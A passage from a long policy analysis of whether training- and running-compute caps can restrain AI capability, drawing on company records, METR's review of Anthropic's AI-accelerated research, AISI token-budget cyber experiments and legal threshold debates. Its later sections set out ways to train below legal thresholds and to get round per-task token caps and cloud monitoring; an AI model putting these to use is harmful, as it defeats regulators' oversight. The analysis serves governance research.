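|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The rule would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which scores 12 points higher. To stop o3 as well, a regulator would have to set the limit above 0.902, and a limit just above 0.904 would also stop GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. No limit on loss separates the stronger reasoning models, o1 and o3, from GPT-4o without also stopping GPT-4.5, because the differences in loss between them are tiny or zero.

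The scores do not depend much on Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, eighteen months after GPT-4o came out. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is about 18 of the roughly 25 points between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Thezvi points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that period came from RL and from models that reason before answering.

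RL and reasoning both use compute, so o3's extra capability took extra compute. A limit on total training compute, unlike one on loss, would at least count the RL. Whether o3 would have exceeded that limit depends on how much compute its RL took, which the loss charts don't show because they are plotted against time.

The table also contains some evidence that better pretraining improves capability. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A well-pretrained model will probably be fairly good even with little further training, though further training may also make a mediocre one much better than its loss suggests.

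Loss is therefore easier to predict than the capabilities that come with it, which makes it hard to use for setting a limit. OpenAI expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and at the pace Cotra and colleagues measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be, and writes that nobody could have predicted with certainty which abilities would appear at the levels OpenAI has already passed. The lowest loss achievable on text is also unknown, and he expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near that floor.

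### Models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California and New York law. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, disclosed the same thing that day. The compute count includes RL, and IT之家 adds that many models used far less than the threshold. According to Faisal, some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier, and outsiders had assumed much higher figures.

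In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who had just published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The company added that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's note, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on AECI. More than a year later, Anthropic was still advancing the frontier with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would not have affected most of the 2026 releases.

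But "below 10^26" covers a wide range. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 10^25 FLOP to train and a later model took 9 × 10^25, both would fit the disclosures even though the second used nine times as much. The disclosures therefore give an upper limit on training compute for most of these models, but don't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

"Most" also allows exceptions, most likely the largest models. In Kaplan's comparison of recent Claude models by size, the largest is Fable 5.2. The disclosure covers only released models, not the internal system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve, so it would still be true if that system took several times 10^26 FLOP. In that case, a cap that allowed nearly all the released models might have blocked the company's most capable one.

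Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has done more than compute to raise capabilities in recent years, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because a developer may need to run many experiments to find a method for training a strong model with little compute.

### What sped Anthropic up

METR's staff examined Anthropic's records, including unpublished figures, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much AI was contributing to the change. METR reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

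METR had unusually deep access. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

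In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR handed over a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

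METR's central measurement is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement is also that progress has doubled in speed, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

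METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which is the finding most relevant to compute caps. It had Anthropic's compute figures as well as the scores. Compute growing at the same rate as before can explain why models keep improving at the same rate, but not why they began to improve twice as fast. METR thinks that most of the change now comes from researchers using AI in their work. Infobae reports a rough estimate of 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty.

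METR did not find that training compute had stopped contributing. Suppose, for illustration, that a company used to gain 10 index points a year, 5 from growing compute and 5 from better methods, and now gains 19. If compute still contributes 5, methods now contribute 14. Freezing the company's training compute would once have cut its annual gain by half, from 10 points to 5. It would now cut the gain by about a quarter, from 19 points to 14.

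Every AI agent that writes code or analyses an experiment also needs compute to run, and METR's finding is compatible with growth in that use. A cap on training runs would not restrict it, but a limit on all of a company's research compute would. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months in training compute, compute for experiments, algorithms or data. It says it is not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

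Some of the evidence for AI's contribution is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because employees put little effort into answering and partly because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

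More broadly, index points may not measure progress that matters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work. METR acknowledges that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and may exaggerate the speed-up. It also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low, including signs that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects. The doubling is therefore best read as applying to well-specified tasks. These include a good deal of programming, so the figure is relevant to risk, but it can't be applied to everything a model does.

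### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

If methods keep improving, a cap fixed in FLOP permits more capability every year. The increase depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, *r*, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years, so the requirement falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(*r*) years.

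Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to about 60. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about 6. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
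| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | About 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A regulator who wanted to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower the cap at the same rate. At a factor of 6 per year, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall below 3 × 10^24 within two years. By then it would also restrict many ordinary models that nobody considered dangerous when the rule was written.

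A cap that erodes still slows progress, because developers lose the contribution of growing compute. Training runs grew about fourfold a year in the period Heim and Koessler describe. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that growth gives a 24-fold yearly increase in effective compute, meaning the compute a developer would have needed with the old methods. If a cap froze the size of training runs, the increase would be only sixfold, and a year's progress at the uncapped rate would take ln(24)/ln(6), or about 1.8 years. With a threefold efficiency gain it would take 2.3 years, and with a 60-fold gain about 1.3. A freeze would therefore roughly halve the pace in the lower cases and add only a few months in the highest one. These estimates assume that methods improve as fast under a cap as without one, which is disputed.

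The estimates differ so widely partly because they measure different things. Low figures tend to come from pretraining, where researchers measure how much less compute a newer recipe needs to reach a fixed loss. The highest figures come from benchmarks and measure catching up: researchers take a score that a leading model has already reached and find the later model that matches it with the least training compute. These figures include gains from RL and reasoning as well as pretraining, but they also include score increases from developers tuning models to well-known tests and from test questions leaking into training data. Catching up is still the relevant measure for a regulator worried that smaller developers will soon build today's most dangerous models.

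Epoch AI describes a method between the two, which combines the trend in frontier models' capability scores with data on their training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. The estimate's accuracy depends on the compute data, most of which outsiders have had to estimate. If Kaplan is right that they have typically guessed too high, the method may have attributed some software gains to compute. For example, if researchers believed that a model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train when it took 10^26, they would have overlooked a fivefold gain in efficiency. But if they overestimated the compute for older and newer models by the same factor, the errors would not change the estimated yearly rate of efficiency gains.

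Gains in efficiency are also uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the change in 2017 and 2018 from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Another gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a mistake about how to scale up training by switching to "Chinchilla-optimal" scaling. A mistake like that can be corrected only once, so an average rate that includes the gain may be too high for years in which nobody finds a comparable error and too low for years in which someone does.

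Magic's pretraining recipe shows how large a single company's gain can be. Its fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro equals 2.2 years of progress at a rate of 6 times a year. Magic says the matching run cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half the compute of GPT-3, released in 2020. It then scaled the recipe up tenfold for about $4 million and beat every open base model on perplexity tests. By Magic's own scaling laws, a model that good would otherwise cost more than $100 million to train. These results cover only pretraining, so they do not show that Magic could match a leading company's finished model after RL. But a cap that allowed a $4 million run would do little to hold back work on pretraining.

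A cap may erode more slowly than the table suggests, because some improvements work better the more compute a developer has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM at different sizes. With about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer did as well as an LSTM with 6 times as much compute. With about 10^17 FLOP, it matched an LSTM with 28 times as much, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubled its advantage. The researchers extrapolated to an advantage of 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

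Measuring only the end result would show a 91-fold gain in efficiency, but a developer limited to 10^15 FLOP would have gained only sixfold from the same idea. Past rates of efficiency improvement come from years when compute grew quickly, so they may partly depend on that growth. A developer capped at 10^26 FLOP would keep the full benefit of methods that already work at that scale. It would miss the additional gains those methods bring at 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP, and it might never notice ideas that help only at those larger scales.

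### When chips ran short

All these records come from companies that were buying more chips every year, and none shows a leading developer working under a cap. The closest case is OpenAI's shortage in 2025, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes.

Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run its models, at the start of 2025. Pretraining at that scale would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, occupying around half the company's supply for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

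Developers had by then found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and GPT-4.5 had disappointed. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI had to choose between a huge pretraining run and other uses for its chips, and it shifted its effort to the other uses. A developer under a cap on pretraining would have the same incentive to shift.

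But this kind of shortage is much milder than a binding cap. OpenAI still had hundreds of thousands of GPUs to divide among research, RL and customers, and it expected to have more the following year. It could postpone the larger run, and the fall in its models' loss since February 2026 shows that pretraining improvements resumed. A company under a permanent cap could not wait for the next data centre, nor could it use models above the cap to improve smaller ones. Part of a small model's ability may come from a larger model, for example through training on its outputs, and the small model's FLOP count may not include that larger model's compute. The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP come from a company that was free to train above that level.

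Some of the progress since 2024 may also depend on how much a model is allowed to do while it works on a task. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and developers turned to RL. When it checked other measures, it saw an acceleration in three out of four. The exception was WeirdML V2, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks, on which a single straight line fitted progress best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. If that is right, a developer could lose part of the recent progress by restricting what a model may do during a task, without any change to the model's training.

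## Controlled experiments: one model, different running budgets

Experiments on running compute can separate the effect of compute from changes in data and methods, which the companies' records can't do. Testers give one finished model the same tasks and vary only the number of tokens it may use before they stop it. Its parameters don't change, so neither does whatever training taught it to pursue. Apart from chance, any difference in its scores comes from the token budget. The scores measure what the model can do, not whether it behaves worse when it reasons for longer.

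### Raising the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, published its first results on running budgets in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that testers had kept budgets small because older models soon got stuck and wasted extra tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks, and the models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

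Every doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Halving a cap of 50 million tokens would therefore lower this model's success rate by only about five points. A regulator would have to halve the cap between four and five times to bring the rate back to 5%.

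In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work to other fields. They tested six models, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs. In five runs, the testers told it whether each answer was correct, and in the other five, only that they had saved the answer. A model could revise and resubmit until it ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. When its context window filled up, it wrote a summary and continued.

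| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
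| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because their usual budgets were already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has little to check against. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grading or the test software may also have held scores down.

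The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. However, the software around the models was deliberately simple, and better software might have produced higher scores with the same number of tokens. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it is based on twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

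The cyber results were the most consistent. On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

### The hardest tasks and the pace of progress

A tight token budget reduces performance most on long tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with a lot of variation. One of AISI's longest tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert around 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

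Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability (80% for AISI). On its short cyber tasks, AISI estimates a frontier horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the horizon was about seven times longer with 20 times as many tokens.

The budget also affects how fast frontier models appear to improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from an earlier estimate of 8 months. Both estimates used a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the low budget, a 60% steeper trend would shorten it to about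 2.9 months.

Under a running cap of 2.5 million tokens, a developer would wait roughly 13 months to reach the 14-hour horizon that its existing model already has with 50 million tokens. This estimate assumes that the horizon under the cap starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months.

The real delay could be much shorter. Fourteen hours is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. These results fit poorly with a two-hour horizon, so the estimate probably describes the general trend better than it describes the best models. They also mean that a running cap, like a cap in FLOP, can become less effective as newer models do more with the tokens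 they are allowed.

### Longer runs and more attempts

A model can spend extra tokens on a single long attempt, which gives it time to explore, notice mistakes and correct them. It can also make several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. If the model can't solve the task at all, *p* is zero and more attempts don't help. A person or program must also be able to recognise the successful attempt.

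McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same budget. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added less than three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Software tasks take many steps, so a short run may end before the model makes meaningful progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of the six models did worse with it on FrontierMath.

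Answering repeatedly raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the testers told it whether it was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. An attacker often gets this feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails.

Both approaches have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) derives a standard for comparing them on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Suppose one system makes *n* independent attempts at a task and an identical system makes *m*. The best of all *n* + *m* attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first system wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), or odds of *n* to *m*. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points, so making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points on any task.

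Four commercial agents then had up to 100 million tokens to spend on each of fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, the rate above which working longer beats starting again. In the combined results, all four had dropped below that rate by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by more.

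The problems still had room for improvement. On one programming contest that Liu and colleagues examined, the agents levelled off during runs lasting days, while the best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. The agents gained little from what they had already learned about the problem, which suggests that a large token budget would help more if agents used long runs better.

More spending doesn't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recalculated the scores of completed runs as if each had stopped at a lower budget. Success rose with the budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but runs that cost more did not reliably score higher on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. If this pattern held generally, a cap on running budgets would hamper attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are weak evidence that it does.

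Longer reasoning also accounts for much of what reinforcement learning seemed to add to models. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Sonnet model that he assumes it was built on. The newer model scored 34 points higher on hard mathematics problems. Only 6 of those points remained when both models used the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from reasoning for up to 30 times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain. The training was still necessary, because it taught the model to use long reasoning productively, but a strict token limit would have removed most of the benefit even with the same training.

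### Trading training compute for running compute

If running compute raises capability, a developer can train a smaller model and run it for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times as much running compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more running compute. Each of the four tenfold increases in running compute must then improve performance as much as about 5.6 times more training compute. That is within the estimated range, but Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

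*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) directly tested trading training compute for extra attempts, using small models with published copies from partway through training. An early copy of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, had used 92% less training compute than the finished version. With eight attempts at each problem in a programming test, it slightly outscored the finished version's single attempt. In another comparison, an early copy of a model with 2.8 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the problems in eight attempts, while a finished model more than twice its size solved 6.8% in one.

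These models are weak, and one correct attempt was enough to count as a success. When the early and finished copies made the same number of attempts, the finished one generally did better. A developer with plenty of compute would therefore still want to train longer, but one under a training cap could recover some of the lost performance by making more attempts.

It would pay for this every time somebody used the model. Amer and colleagues calculate how many tokens a model can generate before the extra running costs cancel the saving:

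*N*(run) = 6(1 − *r*)/(λ − 1) × *N*(train)

*N*(train) is the number of tokens in the full training run, *r* is the share of the training compute actually spent, and λ is how many times as much compute each use takes. The 6 reflects their assumption that a token takes six times as much compute in training as in use. If a developer stops a run of 3 trillion tokens after a fifth of the compute and each use then takes 16 times as much compute, the saving is gone after 0.96 trillion tokens of use. A popular chatbot could pass that point quickly, but someone with a handful of valuable tasks would never reach it. Ord has the same concern about people who need a model's help only a few times, for instance to learn how to obtain a chemical weapon.

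Developers who expect to make this trade can prepare for it during training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when a developer plans for repeated attempts, the best use of a training budget is to "overtrain" the model, which means training it on more text than the usual recipe recommends for its size.

Compute spent running a model can also help train it. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, then repeatedly trained the network to predict the search's choices. Ord reports that the final system had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from search. Even without search, it played at a professional level. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models but stresses that nobody knows whether improvement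 would stall early. If it worked, a limit on how long customers may run a model would not stop the developer from using long runs internally to train the next one.

### Gains from outside the base model

Adding running compute is one of several ways to improve a finished model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and divides them into three types.

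Inference gains come from the compute used to run a model. For example, when researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters, generate many solutions and repeatedly combine them, it matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Although Google's Gemini 3 is generally better than DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat it on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens.

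Systems gains come from the software and tools around a model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Epoch AI likewise says that Claude Code makes Anthropic's model much better at programming by giving it access to tools. Once someone publishes a design like this, others can copy it with few resources.

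Asset gains come from things that few people have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They concede that people without these assets can hardly estimate the gains, because they can't test a model with them. Goemans and colleagues also expect further gains if developers put models into robots, let them keep learning after release, or deploy so many that their interactions matter.

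One objection is that the base model still sets the limit. Big Sleep and most of the other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator who controls those models controls what people can build on them. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best results may continue to come from the best models, but argue that improvements outside the model raise what everyone else can do, so more people can reach a dangerous level even if the frontier doesn't advance. They therefore want other forms of oversight alongside the regulation of models.

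AISI's results support part of the objection. On most of the benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues used, newer models given a large budget solved harder tasks, and solved them more reliably. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress before using its 100 million tokens, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond it. Holding back the base model therefore also reduces what extra running compute can add. But it does little about models that are already good enough for a particular harmful task, and the Qwen example suggests that even a small model can gain a lot from extra running compute.

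### Who could enforce a running cap

A cap on training compute, like the legal thresholds that count only training, does not account for the capability that users and developers add afterwards. Two people can get very different capabilities from the same permitted model if one can afford twenty times as many tokens. A regulator who sets a training cap would need to judge a model by what it can do with a large budget and good tools, and then leave a margin for improvements that nobody has found yet.

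A cap on running compute reduces capability, as AISI's low-budget tests show. Limited hardware has a similar effect, because it forces a choice between long runs and many users. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That would slow the spread of a powerful model through the economy, but it would do much less to stop someone who has only one task in mind.

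A cap on each task can be enforced only by whoever controls the machines. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut a session off after a set number of tokens, but a user might ask for a summary of the work so far and paste it into a new session, much as the models in AISI's tests continued from their own summaries. If the model's parameters are public or stolen, whoever owns or rents the chips decides how long it runs. Those chips can be spread across different data centres, each running separate attempts. Ord expects this to make data-centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls less effective.

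Cloud companies rent out much of the hardware, so they could in principle watch for dangerous use. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks on customers, automated searches for harmful content and alerts for unusual patterns of computing. They think these would work best together but see serious obstacles in privacy law, cost and the difficulty of inspecting confidential work. They also doubt that a harmful job would use enough compute to stand out. AISI's March experiments support that doubt, since runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

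## Legal thresholds and how developers stay below them

Lawmakers based their thresholds on training compute because regulators can measure it far more easily than the compute used to run a model. Researchers have debated since 2023 whether training compute also reliably indicates how dangerous a model is. The question became more urgent in 2026, when a serious incident fell outside California's law and Anthropic disclosed that most of its new models were below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

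### The case for counting training compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a rough measure of risk because better measures, such as tests of what a model can do, are harder to carry out and usually come too late. A regulator can't test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. But a developer has to reserve chips for a large run in advance, so it can report the size of the run before training starts.

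Companies that rent out chips can also check the figure without seeing a customer's data or code, because they know how many chips the customer used and for how long. Ansari considers this feasible today because cloud companies already keep such records for billing. Software has also used signals such as power use and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their activity.

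A compute threshold also exempts developers who can't afford a large training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate of around $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A startup with a tenth of that budget would avoid the legal and safety-testing costs that the law imposes on OpenAI.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in late 2024, defends compute thresholds against critics, arguing that if the law judged every model by its measured dangers, every developer would have to run expensive tests, mostly on models that obviously pose no catastrophic risk. The article proposes testing only the models above a threshold and restricting only those that do badly. It suggests setting the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5. Regulators could raise it if the new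 generation turned out to be harmless. This plan works only if new dangers appear first in the models that took the most compute to train.

### Why the right number keeps moving

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Many techniques that greatly improve a model add nothing to its training FLOP, so a training-compute threshold doesn't count them. Legislators who set a threshold also have to guess which abilities will appear at that scale, which even developers can't predict reliably.

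Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for closer scrutiny. They concede that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. Hooker's worry about speed has proved more accurate. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about fifteen months, and few legislatures amend a law that quickly.

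Whether to raise or lower the threshold is also unclear. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower it as methods improve, and to raise it if large models prove harmless or if cheaper chips bring too many small companies under the law. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a fixed threshold catches more small companies as compute gets cheaper, but raising it misses small models that have caught up with older large ones. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

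California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was meant to protect small companies by covering only models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the bill's effective threshold would have risen even as better methods gave a reason to lower it. An earlier draft, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have accounted for better methods, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. Transformer calls this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but would still accept it.

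### Ways to train below the line

Developers lawfully avoid a threshold when they choose a permitted method because it keeps the official compute count low. Lawmakers can respond by changing what they count. Evasion means hiding or misreporting compute that the law does count, so it calls for inspections and penalties. A threshold can also become obsolete without anyone trying to stay below it, as better methods let developers train strong models with less compute. Lawmakers then need to update the threshold.

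Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques a developer could use to avoid the legal compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110. The order has since been revoked, but its threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None, but the law may leave the second stage out of the count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
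| Expanding a smaller model | 20 to 76% | For expanded models, lower the line to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Distilling or otherwise reusing a model | Up to about 10 times | Cover the new model if the old one was above the line, or lower the line tenfold for reused models |
| Running the model for longer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more running compute | Convert the extra running compute into training compute and add it to the total |

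Fine-tuning is the simplest case. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later add 2 × 10^25 of general training. The executive order did not specify whether to add the two figures. Pistillo and Villalobos would add them, but they would ignore additions below 15% of the original compute because more than 80,000 variants of Meta's Llama models alone were already online. They chose 15% because, by a standard scaling law, about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement.

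This cut-off could miss large performance gains. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. California and New York avoid the problem by counting all of a developer's fine-tuning and RL, and the EU's recital 111 also counts fine-tuning before release.

To expand a model, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because some of its parameters are already trained. In one set of experiments, expanded models needed about half the usual compute. At the top of the estimated range of savings, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP needs only 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. California's definition counts the compute from both stages of training, so a developer can't get below the threshold by splitting a large run in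 two. An expanded model can still fall below it by using less compute in total, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for expanded models.

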